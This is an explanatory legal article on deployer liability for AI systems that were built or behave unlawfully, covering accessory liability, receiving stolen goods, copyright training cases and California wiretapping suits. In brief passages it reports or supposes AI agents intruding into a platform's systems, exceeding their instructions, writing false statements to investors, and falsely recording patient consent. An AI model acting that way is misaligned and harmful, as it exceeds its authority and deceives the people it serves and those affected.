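# When organisations are liable for deploying AI systems that were built or behave unlawfully

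## What does it mean to deploy an AI system that was built or behaves unlawfully?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A hospital might buy a diagnostic tool, for example, or a bank might license a fraud detector. The organisation that trains a model, or builds a system and supplies it to others, is the developer (called the "provider" in EU legislation). The organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its own work is the deployer. The developer may have broken the law in making the system, or the system may do things in use that would be unlawful if a person did them. Deployer liability concerns when the deployer must pay damages or a fine, or give up the system, as a result.

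The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, starts from the fact that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A claimant must instead find a liable person or company, and there may be none, which the Commission calls a "liability gap". It adds that such a gap is not always a defect, since the law already leaves many harms without a liable party.

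Suppose an employer that receives several thousand job applications a year licenses a CV-screening system from a software vendor, which built it on a larger company's language model. The system ranks applicants, and recruiters interview those near the top. Eight months later, the head of personnel reads in the press that the larger company trained its model on unlawfully obtained data. The employer did not take the data itself, but it paid for a product that might not exist in its present form without that data, and it benefits from the product every working day.

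### The supply chain

The Law Commission lists seven steps in building and using an AI system: collecting data, training the model, designing software around it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task), testing it, releasing or deploying it, and monitoring it in use. One company may do several of these or only one, some steps repeat, and the companies may be in different countries. In the employer's case, the chain runs from the people whose writing or records went into the training data, through the model developer and the vendor, to the employer and then the applicants. Possible victims include the people at the start of the chain, who complain about how the model was made, and the applicants at the end, who complain about what it did to them.

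Control is spread unevenly along this chain. In the Commission's example, a healthcare provider can stop using a diagnostic system at any moment but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data may have shaped the system a great deal, though it never meets a patient. Courts and legislators have faced this problem before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the snail in the ginger beer case, the producer and not the retailer was ultimately liable in negligence. European product liability rules from the 1980s onwards put responsibility partly on those best able to reduce the harm and insure against it. On that reasoning, the case for holding the employer liable is weak for wrongs committed in training, which it could not have prevented, and stronger for harm that it could have stopped.

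How much the deployer changes the model also matters. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg describe a range from using a model off the shelf, through adjusting its settings or connecting it to the customer's documents, to fine-tuning and finally distillation, in which a smaller model learns to mimic a larger one. They treat any output as the joint product of the original developer and whoever customised the model, with the customiser's share growing as the changes become more extensive. To separate the two contributions, they suggest keeping the unmodified model and running the same test on both versions. If only the customised version misbehaves, the fault probably lies in the customisation.

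*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls a company that modifies someone else's model a "downstream developer". The vendor fits this description, but the employer doesn't as long as it uses the product as supplied. If the employer fine-tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions, it would begin to take on a developer's role and could commit the same wrongs as a developer.

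### Three ways of getting a model

Possessing a model is different from controlling it, and how a deployer gets the model largely determines both. Possessing a model means having its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can copy them as a file.

Many deployers use a model by sending text over the internet to the developer's servers and receiving an answer. The model's weights stay on those servers, so these deployers possess no part of the model. They control only the instructions they give it, a few settings and whether to stop using it. The developer can change or withdraw the model without asking them.

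A deployer that downloads a model's weights both possesses and controls the model. It can run the model on its own hardware, retrain it, remove its safety features and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it. Williams and colleagues warn, for much the same reason, that modification may pose greater risks when a developer releases the weights.

The employer got its model by the remaining route, as part of other software. The vendor chooses the model and may replace it, and the customer may not know which model it is using. The customer usually has little control over the model and doesn't possess a copy unless the software installs one on the customer's own machines. Even then, the customer often has no practical way to open or change the file. Whatever the route, the deployer decides what to use the system for and whether to act on its output.

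### Unlawful building and unlawful behaviour

An AI system is built unlawfully if its developer breaks the law in making or releasing it. A developer does this if it downloads pirated books for training, gathers people's medical posts without the legal grounds that European data protection law requires, or trains on source code that a departing engineer stole from a rival. Skipping legally required safety tests also counts. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them.

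An AI system behaves unlawfully when, in use, it does something that would breach the law or a duty of care if a person or company did it. A screening tool may mark down older applicants. A call-centre assistant may record customers and pass on the recordings without everyone's consent, where the law requires it. Systems can also break into computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions without a human approving each one) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case involves both unlawful behaviour, in the intrusion, and an alleged fault in how OpenAI built and tested the models.

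Often an AI system was built unlawfully or behaves unlawfully, but not both. A model trained on stolen files may still rank applicants fairly, and training on licensed data doesn't prevent discrimination. The employer can test for discrimination by comparing the scores of similar applicants, but it can't learn from the scores where the model developer got its books. The developer also finished the unlawful building before the employer signed anything, whereas each unlawful ranking happens in the employer's own recruitment.

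Courts have begun to decide who is liable when an AI system behaves unlawfully. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent. Developers have faced many lawsuits for allegedly building AI systems unlawfully, but there are few clear answers about whether their customers are also liable.

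### Whether training was lawful is often unsettled

A deployer may find that nobody can yet say whether its system's developer broke the law. US copyright law is the clearest example. Developers copy books, articles and images to train on them, often without permission, and defend the copying under fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Williams (2026) surveyed the cases in early November 2026 and reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that the courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

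In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in favour of AI companies on fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also ruled for the developer, but warned that copying copyrighted works for training would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions dealt with particular uses on the records before the judges, so later cases will depend on their own facts.

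Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. The suit was one of dozens of such suits, and the settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, according to The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). But a settlement creates no precedent, so Alsup's distinction between training and acquisition remains one trial judge's view. That distinction also makes the employer's newspaper story harder to interpret, because "trained on unlawfully obtained data" might describe a model whose training was lawful but whose developer had earlier broken the law to get the books.

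The first US appeals court to rule on AI training reached the opposite result, on very different facts. ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote some 25,000 training memos for ROSS, taking many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that editors place above each judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that the use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. The opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls it "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and notes that the product was not generative AI, since it returned passages from existing judgments and wrote nothing new.

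*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that ROSS argued its users never saw a headnote, because the headnotes only served to train the system. The court focused instead on the purpose of the finished product. ROSS, like Westlaw, ultimately used the headnotes to help researchers find law, which made its use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also could have written its questions from ten million free judgments, and it was building a substitute for the service it copied from. This reasoning would seem to threaten the employer's CV-screening model less if it were trained on novels, with which it does not compete, than if it were trained on a rival's screening questions.

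The ruling's reach is disputed. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect an almost immediate test of its reasoning in pending AI cases. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should worry companies sued over generative AI. CCIA, a technology industry association, defends training as fair use in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) and looks to the combined suits against OpenAI, still undecided in November 2026, to resolve the matter. Fair use is an American doctrine, whereas Britain and the EU rely on lists of specific exceptions, so training that is lawful in California may be unlawful in London.

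ROSS's customers, including some law firms that had switched from Westlaw, were deployers too. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, ROSS closed its platform in 2021, and the appeal ruling came five years later. A firm that asked when it bought the product whether ROSS had trained its system lawfully could not have had an authoritative answer until long after the platform closed.

### What the deployer knew

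Deployers buy AI systems without being sure that they are lawful, so their liability depends heavily on the state of mind that a rule requires. Rules range from those that hold even wholly innocent deployers liable to those that apply only to deployers who want the wrong done.

| Mental state | What a claimant must show | The employer's case |
|---|---|---|
| None required | The deployer did the forbidden act | The employer is liable from the first day, though it could not have found out |
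| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable organisation in its position would have found out | The trade press carried the story for weeks and nobody in personnel looked |
| Wilful blindness | The deployer suspected the fact and deliberately avoided confirming it | The head of personnel reads the story and tells staff not to ask the vendor |
| Knowledge | The deployer actually knew | The vendor confirms in writing where the data came from |
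| Purpose | The deployer wanted the wrong to happen | The employer orders a model trained on a competitor's stolen recruitment files |

English criminal law also uses recklessness, which means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. It overlaps with wilful blindness but does not require that the person tried to stay ignorant.

A deployer's knowledge can grow while its conduct stays the same. The employer knew nothing about the pirated books when it signed the contract. After reading the article it at least suspects, and if it writes to the vendor and gets an honest reply, it knows. Under a rule that requires knowledge, the same daily use of the same software might become wrongful between March and May. But an employer that knows the facts may still not know whether they amount to a wrong. It may learn which pirate site the books came from while judges still disagree about whether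 training on them was lawful.

Knowledge is also harder to prove against an organisation, because organisations know things only through people. The Law Commission explains that in English criminal law, a company generally has a guilty state of mind only if a court can attribute a relevant individual's state of mind to it. If a junior recruiter reads the article, the employer may therefore still not "know" what it says. Information held only by the AI system does not count. The Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors unsupervised and learns that false statements increase sales. Prosecutors would struggle to prove knowledge because no employee knew of the statements, and they might also struggle to prove recklessness if the risk had seemed remote.

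Blycha and colleagues take a stricter view, at least on the lower rungs. They argue that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, any deployer now knows or ought to know that this kind of harm can happen, even if nobody could predict the particular act. This is persuasive for unlawful behaviour, where the incidents are public and of a recognisable type. The argument is weaker for systems that were built unlawfully, because the employer can infer little about what its own vendor's supplier did from the fact that some developers have used pirated books.

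### Three grounds for liability

A claimant who can prove the required state of mind still needs a reason to hold the deployer responsible, and three are available.

The deployer may have committed a wrong of its own. If an employer rejects applicants because of their race, it discriminates, and it hardly matters that software ranked them or that a developer designed the software badly. The employer would also commit its own wrong if it copied protected works or mishandled personal data itself. Rules of this kind often require little or no fault. Under United States copyright law, for example, a person who copies a protected work without permission or a legal excuse is liable even if they believed the copying was lawful.

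The deployer may instead be liable as an accessory, for helping with someone else's wrong. Accessory liability requires a wrong by the developer, assistance or encouragement from the deployer, and usually a high degree of fault, such as knowledge or intent. The employer's best answer to such a claim is timing. The model developer had finished copying before the employer became a customer, so the employer could hardly have assisted it, although its licence fees may help to pay for the next model.

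The deployer may instead hold, or profit from, the proceeds of the wrong without having helped commit it. English law has a claim for "knowing receipt", which the Law Commission describes as receiving trust property in the knowledge that it came from a breach of trust, and the rules on stolen goods rest on a similar idea. How the deployer gets access to the model matters here. A deployer that downloaded the weights holds a file produced by the unlawful training, even if it is disputed whether that file contains copies of the works. The employer, whose vendor runs everything on remote servers, holds only ranked lists of applicants, so a claimant would have to argue that benefiting from the model's use is enough for liability.

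## When is a deployer an accessory to the developer's wrong?

English courts treat an accessory as a party to the whole of another's wrong, even if its part was small, as Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Sea Shepherd UK v Fish & Fish Limited* (2015). If the employer with the CV-screening system were an accessory to unlawful copying, the copyright owners could claim their full loss from it and leave the employer to recover a share from the developer. Accessory liability therefore needs strict conditions, or every customer of a law-breaking company would risk being liable for its wrongs.

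### What a claimant must prove

In American tort law, a person is liable for another's wrong if they know that the other's conduct is a breach of duty and give it substantial assistance or encouragement. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this rule to the live-in partner of a burglar who had killed a man during a break-in. She took no part in the burglaries, but she kept the books and handled the paperwork for selling what he stole, and the court held her liable for the death. When Congress later let victims of terrorism sue those who aid it, it named *Halberstam* as the proper legal framework (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*).

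The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An ISIS member had killed a man in a Turkish nightclub, and his family sued several social media companies, alleging that they knew the group recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It defined aiding and abetting as conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Courts still look for both knowledge and substantial assistance, but a weaker showing on one calls for a stronger showing on the other, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explained. The companies had known a good deal but had given ISIS no special help, since it used the platforms on the same terms as a billion other people.

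Two years later the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. In the opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Justice Kagan accepted that the makers knew some dealers broke the law. But she reasoned that a merchant who sells to everyone on equal terms does not become an accomplice whenever a buyer misuses the goods, and that failing to stop a wrong rarely counts as aiding it. The makers also sold through independent distributors, and Mexico gave no reason to think they watched individual dealers two levels down the chain. The employer is likewise two levels from the model developer, and paying a licence fee is as routine as the gun makers' sales.

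English tort law is narrower still, since even knowingly helping a wrongdoer is not enough for liability. In *Sea Shepherd*, a fish farm alleged that an American conservation charity's ship had rammed its cage off Malta and released the tuna. It sued the charity's British affiliate, which had passed on £1,730 in donations from a mailshot that promised to "seize, cut, confiscate and destroy" illegal nets. The judges agreed that the defendant must have given more than trivial assistance, under a common design with the main wrongdoer to do the act that turns out to be unlawful. The common design can be a tacit understanding. The court held by three to two that the affiliate was not liable, because the majority accepted the trial judge's finding that its contribution was minimal. Lord Sumption, who dissented on that point, said that requiring a shared intention protects people's freedom to do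 things that are lawful in themselves.

Under English law, an accessory must also know the facts that make the act wrongful. In the UK Supreme Court's *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another* (2024), a brother and sister were directors of a clothing company whose polo-player logos infringed a rival's trade marks. The company was liable regardless of fault. The Court held that the siblings were not liable, because the trial judge had not found that they knew the essential facts that made the use of the logos wrongful. However, a claimant need not show that the accessory realised the act was a tort, as Lord Neuberger said in *Sea Shepherd*.

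This difference could matter for AI training. An English court might decide that a deployer had the required knowledge once it knew what the developer had copied and that the owners had not agreed. An American claimant must prove that the deployer knew of a breach of duty, which will be hard while judges disagree about fair use.

Unlike an accessory in tort, a criminal accomplice doesn't have to share a common design. Lord Sumption described criminal complicity in 2015 as any positive act of assistance by someone who knows the circumstances that make up the offence. A year later, in *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court held that the accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. Foreseeing the crime is only evidence of that intention.

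Under US federal criminal law, an accessory must take an affirmative act with the intent of facilitating the offence. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order pharmacy met this standard. It sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 morphine tablets a month, when the average physician needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year. It also gave him special discounts on his largest orders, although federal officials had warned it that law-breaking doctors were using it as a source. Few deployers have a comparable relationship with a developer.

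### *Cox v. Sony* and the customer's position

Copyright owners in the United States have found it harder to sue accessories since 25 March 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal file-sharing, and over about two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying the connections involved. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox.

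Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement (the copyright form of accessory liability) only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. A claimant can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement, as some file-sharing companies did when they marketed their software as a tool for piracy, or that the service was tailored to infringement, meaning that it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that particular customers will infringe isn't enough. Lower courts had accepted knowledge plus a material contribution for over fifty years, but the Court seems to have rejected that standard, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026).

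Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out too many grounds for liability. Under its rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability to a customer who said his previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting available in copyright cases and let courts infer intent when a defendant knows that its help is substantially certain to lead to a wrong. Even on her view, Cox was not liable, because the notices identified only a connection, and Cox could not tell which member of a household, or which of a regional provider's thousands of customers, had shared the files.

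*Cox* concerned a supplier whose customers infringed copyright. A deployer's position is the reverse, because it is the customer of the alleged infringer. Early commentary on what the ruling means for AI has also looked at suppliers. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to protect AI companies whose users generate infringing content. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, imagines parties citing it in disputes about AI systems that go wrong though nobody designed them to.

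Some of the reasoning also applies to customers. If a company that keeps serving known infringers is not liable, a company that merely keeps buying from one probably shouldn't be either. Inducement can apply too, because a customer can urge a developer to copy, just as a software company can urge its users to. The tailored-service test doesn't fit customers, because their main contribution is money, which has many lawful uses.

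A deployer would lack one of Cox's advantages, however, because it usually knows, or can ask, which company trained its model. Under Justice Sotomayor's approach, which only two justices took, a deployer could be in a weaker position than Cox was if it was sure that a named developer would copy pirated books to fill its order.

### Help that comes after training

Even a deployer that knows all about the developer's wrong is not an accessory unless it helped the developer commit it. Most deployers, like the employer, become customers only after training has finished. Receiving offences, such as handling stolen goods, cover people who help or benefit afterwards.

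A claimant might reply that developers keep training new models, which subscriptions pay for. The burglar's partner in *Halberstam* did her paperwork after each theft, but it supported a business that went on to commit more thefts. A small payment would not always protect a subscriber. Three of the five judges in *Sea Shepherd* doubted that even £1,730 was trivial in itself, and Lord Kerr suggested that the affiliate's position might have been different if it had channelled most of the campaign's funding.

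This reply still fails against most customers. Lord Sumption pointed out that the American charity's activities were mostly lawful, so the fish farm had to show that the affiliate had helped with the unlawful part, not just with the charity's work in general. A subscription to a large AI company similarly pays for salaries, electricity and research, and perhaps for some unlawful copying. American law allows liability for aiding a whole course of misconduct, but Justice Kagan's opinion requires the help to be "pervasive, systemic, and culpable", and an ordinary subscription is none of these. A customer would be more likely to be liable if the developer had hardly any lawful business, for example if it sold only searches of stolen medical records and kept adding new ones.

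The timing problem does not arise if the deployer pays before training. Suppose a hospital group commits £5 million in January to a diagnostic model that the developer will train in the summer. The money then helps to fund whatever the developer does, and the dispute is about what the hospital group knew in January. In *Sea Shepherd*, Lord Neuberger said that a defendant is not liable merely because it believed its partner might act unlawfully, but may be if it knew that the partner intended to, or that this was inevitable in practice. Having heard that AI companies sometimes use pirated material would therefore not make the hospital group liable, but it could be if the developer's sales presentation named a pirate website as a source.

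A developer's contractual promise to use only lawful data might help the hospital, but only if the hospital believed the developer would keep it. Lord Neuberger said that a party who knows what a plan involves cannot normally accept the plan and disown the parts it dislikes. But he saw a powerful case for excusing someone who agreed to help only on condition that nobody broke the law, and who honestly thought the others would comply.

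A customer that commissions a model may cause the developer to commit a wrong, rather than merely pay for the model. English law calls this procuring. The customer must induce a particular developer to commit an identifiable wrong, and must know the essential facts, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Lifestyle Equities*. An employer that orders a model trained on a competitor's stolen recruitment files meets those conditions. Ordering "a model that ranks nurses well" does not meet them, because the developer can build such a model lawfully.

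Instructions to AI agents raise a similar difficulty. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a very general instruction is not evidence of specific knowledge or wilful blindness. Their example is a user who asks for a report on market trends and whose agent sends out other agents to copy protected material.

A deployer that commissions a model in the United States could also be vicariously liable for copyright infringement, under a separate doctrine that *Cox* did not change. The doctrine applies to someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if they don't know about the infringement. The appeals court found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online, as the Congressional Research Service explains. An ordinary deployer has no power over training, but one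 that negotiates a right to inspect and veto training data gains some and so moves closer to liability. This could discourage deployers from checking the data.

Ordinary customers come closest to giving real assistance when they supply the training data. If an employer uploads CVs to a vendor whose terms let it train on them, the employer is providing data for the training before it happens. If that training is unlawful, perhaps because nobody told the applicants about it, the employer would struggle to argue that its help was trivial. The employer may also know the essential facts, since its contract sets out what the vendor can do.

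### Wrongs that happen during use

The timing problem does not arise when the developer commits the wrong while the deployer is using the system. California's wiretapping law has produced the most rulings on such cases. Section 631 of the state's Penal Code forbids outsiders from listening in on a call or reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone taking part. It also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" the eavesdropper. The section exempts the parties to a conversation, so a business does not breach it by listening to its own customers. But if the business connects another company's AI to the line, that company may be an eavesdropper and the business its accessory.

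In *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare Corporation* (2025), the federal district court for eastern California applied this to a deployer. VITAS, which runs hospices, used software from a company called Invoca to record and transcribe callers, and an AI program sorted the transcripts into a searchable database for VITAS. Charmaine Tate rang about hospice care for her grandmother and, on her account, nobody told her that Invoca was involved. VITAS was the only defendant when it asked the court to dismiss her claim. The court refused, holding that Invoca might have broken section 631 and that VITAS might be liable for helping Invoca reach the calls. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so VITAS could still win on the evidence.

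The ruling depended on whether Invoca was an outsider. California courts treat a tape recorder as an extension of the person who uses it, but treat a friend who secretly listens on the line as an eavesdropper. Some federal judges treat software like the tape recorder unless its developer actually uses the recordings for its own purposes. Others, including the judge in *Tate*, ask only whether the developer could do so. Invoca met that test because its terms of service let it use client data to improve its services. VITAS replied that a separate agreement ruled this out, but the court could not consider that agreement at that stage. VITAS's exposure therefore came largely from published terms that it could have read before the first call, which would have been far easier than tracing the books in a model's training data.

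Plaintiffs in several other leading cases have sued the developer and left its customers alone:

- In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot sued Google over its call-centre AI. FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the Technological Capability to Violate California's Privacy Laws* lists the companies they called. Google called its product "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", as *The Collapse of Capability Theory* recounts. In February 2025 the court let the claim proceed, and its ruling suggests that the mere ability to use the calls may be enough, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Google was seeking dismissal of amended claims in August 2026, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).
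- In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a woman who rang Domino's to order a pizza was answered by ConverseNow's voice assistant. She sued ConverseNow but not Domino's. The federal court for northern California let her claim proceed because ConverseNow allegedly used the calls to improve its AI.
- In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a court in southern California allowed a similar claim against Invoca itself in November 2025, as Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, report.

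Deployers are still at risk despite this pattern. Farley and Saladrigas warn that plaintiffs' lawyers use developers' published customer lists to find future defendants. They also describe a suit against Sharp Healthcare over an AI tool that allegedly recorded medical visits without consent and then wrote in the notes that the patients had agreed. Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* reports that in December 2025 a judge applied the section to internet communications, not just telephones, and refused to dismiss a claim against the theme park company Six Flags.

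Some deployers have won because the developer did nothing unlawful. One retailer defeated a claim over its website's chat feature by showing that the messages were encrypted throughout, so the chat company could not have read them in transit. Because the chat company had committed no wrong, the retailer could not be liable for aiding one, as Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026) explains.

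In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, decided in January 2026, a caller sued both a telephone platform and the dental company that used it. A federal court in Illinois dismissed her claim, which relied only on the federal Wiretap Act. That Act exempts interceptions by communications providers in the ordinary course of business. Farley and Saladrigas expect future plaintiffs to prefer states with laws like California's. Papa John's and its call-centre operator won a case in June 2026 under a different section of California law, on recording. The judge held that the section did not cover internet calls, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026).

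Courts have not settled how much a deployer must know to be liable under section 631. The court in *Tate* noted that district judges disagree about whether the common-law standard for aiding and abetting applies, and that the federal appeals court above them had not ruled. If it applies, a claimant must prove that the business knew about the eavesdropping and meant to help. Otherwise, the word "employs" could cover any business that hires such a company. Victims can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025). At one violation per call, a year of VITAS's calls would come to $450 million, although Tate's proposed class is smaller because it includes only Californians who called from within the state.

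### The employer before and after the news

Before the head of personnel reads about the pirated books, the employer is not an accessory to the copying under any of these rules, because it did not know of the copying and shared no plan with the developer.

The employer gains some knowledge from the article, but that does not make the fees it has already paid a form of help with copying that ended before it signed. If it keeps paying, some of the money may reach the developer's next project, but only as general funding that passes through the vendor. An English claimant would still be unable to show a common design, and an American one would be unable to show culpable participation.

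The answer could change if the employer learns about copying that has not yet happened. Suppose the vendor tells the employer that the model developer will train a replacement on the same pirated library, and offers a discount to customers who commit now. If the employer accepts, it pays before the copying takes place, knowing the facts and who will do it. An English court could infer a common design if the payment was more than trivial. The employer might also be liable under Justice Sotomayor's approach, whereas the majority in *Cox* would probably require proof that it had encouraged the copying.

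The employer's position is worse if the wrong happens during use. Suppose it adds the vendor's AI telephone interviewer and some applicants live in California. If the vendor is allowed to train on the recordings and nobody tells applicants that the vendor is listening, a section 631 claim could arise from the first interview, perhaps even if the employer never read the vendor's terms. Once someone in personnel has read them, the employer knowingly helps the vendor again with every further interview. It can avoid most of this risk by telling applicants that the vendor is listening and getting their consent before the interview starts.

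## Is using an unlawfully built model like receiving stolen goods?

Most customers avoid accessory liability because they become involved only after the unlawful act. That timing is no defence to receiving stolen goods, which always happens after the theft. If the employer with the CV-screening system knowingly bought a stolen van, it could not defend itself by saying that the theft happened before it had heard of the seller. Authors and musicians often describe pirated training data as "stolen". If courts took that word literally, an organisation that knowingly used a model trained on such data might be in the same position as the van's buyer.

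### What a receiver must do and know

Section 22 of England's Theft Act 1968 makes it an offence to handle stolen goods. The prosecution must prove that someone obtained the goods by theft, fraud or blackmail, and that the defendant dishonestly received them or helped another person to keep, move or sell them. It must also prove that the defendant acted "knowing or believing" that the goods were stolen. In *R v Hall* (1985), the Court of Appeal said that a person believes this if they cannot be certain the goods are stolen but see no other reasonable conclusion. Suspicion is not enough, though a jury may infer belief from a buyer's deliberate failure to ask questions.

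The main US federal offence, in section 2315 of the federal criminal code, applies to anyone who receives, possesses or sells goods worth at least $5,000 that have crossed a state or national border after being stolen. The person must know the goods were stolen. The Model Penal Code, a template that many states have drawn on, requires only that the person believe the property was probably stolen. It presumes that a dealer believes this if they knowingly pay far less than the goods are worth.

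Lawmakers punish receivers because thieves need buyers. A burglar who takes forty laptops has no use for most of them, so burglary would pay much less if nobody bought stolen goods. English law allows up to 14 years in prison for handling stolen goods but only seven for theft. A similar argument applies to AI, since a developer that pirates books does so to sell a better model. Customers could make piracy less profitable by refusing such models, provided they could tell which ones were built this way. Whether punishing buyers reduces theft is an empirical question.

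An owner can win a civil claim even against a buyer who did not know the goods were stolen. In England and the United States, a thief cannot pass on ownership, so a careful buyer of a stolen van must still return it or pay the owner its value. If a fraudster tricked the owner into selling the van, a later buyer who pays in good faith, without notice that the fraudster had no right to sell, can keep it unless the owner had already cancelled the first sale. English law also ends the original owner's title six years after a good-faith purchase.

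Other countries protect buyers more. Italy's civil code makes a good-faith buyer the owner on delivery, even of stolen goods. In France, the owner has three years to reclaim stolen goods, but must refund the price if the buyer bought them at a market or from a dealer in similar goods.

If the CV-screening system were a stolen van, an English court would take it from the employer, however many questions the employer had asked the vendor. An Italian court would consider only what the employer knew on delivery, so the newspaper story eight months later would not affect the outcome.

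### Copying leaves the owner with the original

A model and the text of the books used to train it are information, not physical goods like a van. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a Liverpool University student got hold of the proof of an examination paper before the exam. He meant to return the paper, so prosecutors charged him with stealing the information on it. The court held that confidential information is not property under the Theft Act, so he was not guilty of theft.

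The US Supreme Court reached a similar result for copyright in *Dowling v. United States* (1985). Paul Dowling sold bootleg Elvis Presley records by post, and prosecutors charged him with transporting stolen goods between states. The Court held by six votes to three that the offence did not apply. Nobody had stolen the records themselves, and the copyright owners could still use and license their songs. Justice Blackmun wrote that copyright infringement "does not easily equate with theft, conversion, or fraud". Section 2315 describes stolen goods in the same words as the offence in *Dowling*, so a customer who acquires a model trained on pirated books would have a strong defence to a charge of receiving.

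The strict civil rule on stolen goods has a similar limit in England. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), the House of Lords confirmed that conversion, the tort used to recover goods or their value, covers only tangible things. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 allows for new kinds of digital property, but Parliament mainly had in mind crypto-tokens, which only one person can control at a time. A file that anyone can copy fits the Act much less naturally.

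Even if pirated books counted as stolen goods, a model trained on them would be a different item. The English offence of handling stolen goods also covers what a thief receives in exchange for them. If a thief swaps a stolen watch for a bicycle, the bicycle counts as stolen goods in the thief's hands, and a buyer who knows how the thief got it can be guilty of handling it. But a developer that trains a model on a pirated library does not exchange the library for the model. The developer still has the library afterwards, and the model is a new file of numbers that may contain none of the books.

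### Does the model contain a copy?

Copyright law has its own rules for people who receive unlawful copies, and whether they apply to a model depends on what it contains. Under sections 22 and 23 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes copyright if it imports an "infringing copy", or possesses one in the course of business, and knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This helps copyright owners because much AI training happens outside the UK.

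The picture agency Getty Images relied on these sections in its January 2023 lawsuit against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped its claim about the training. It argued instead that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2025).

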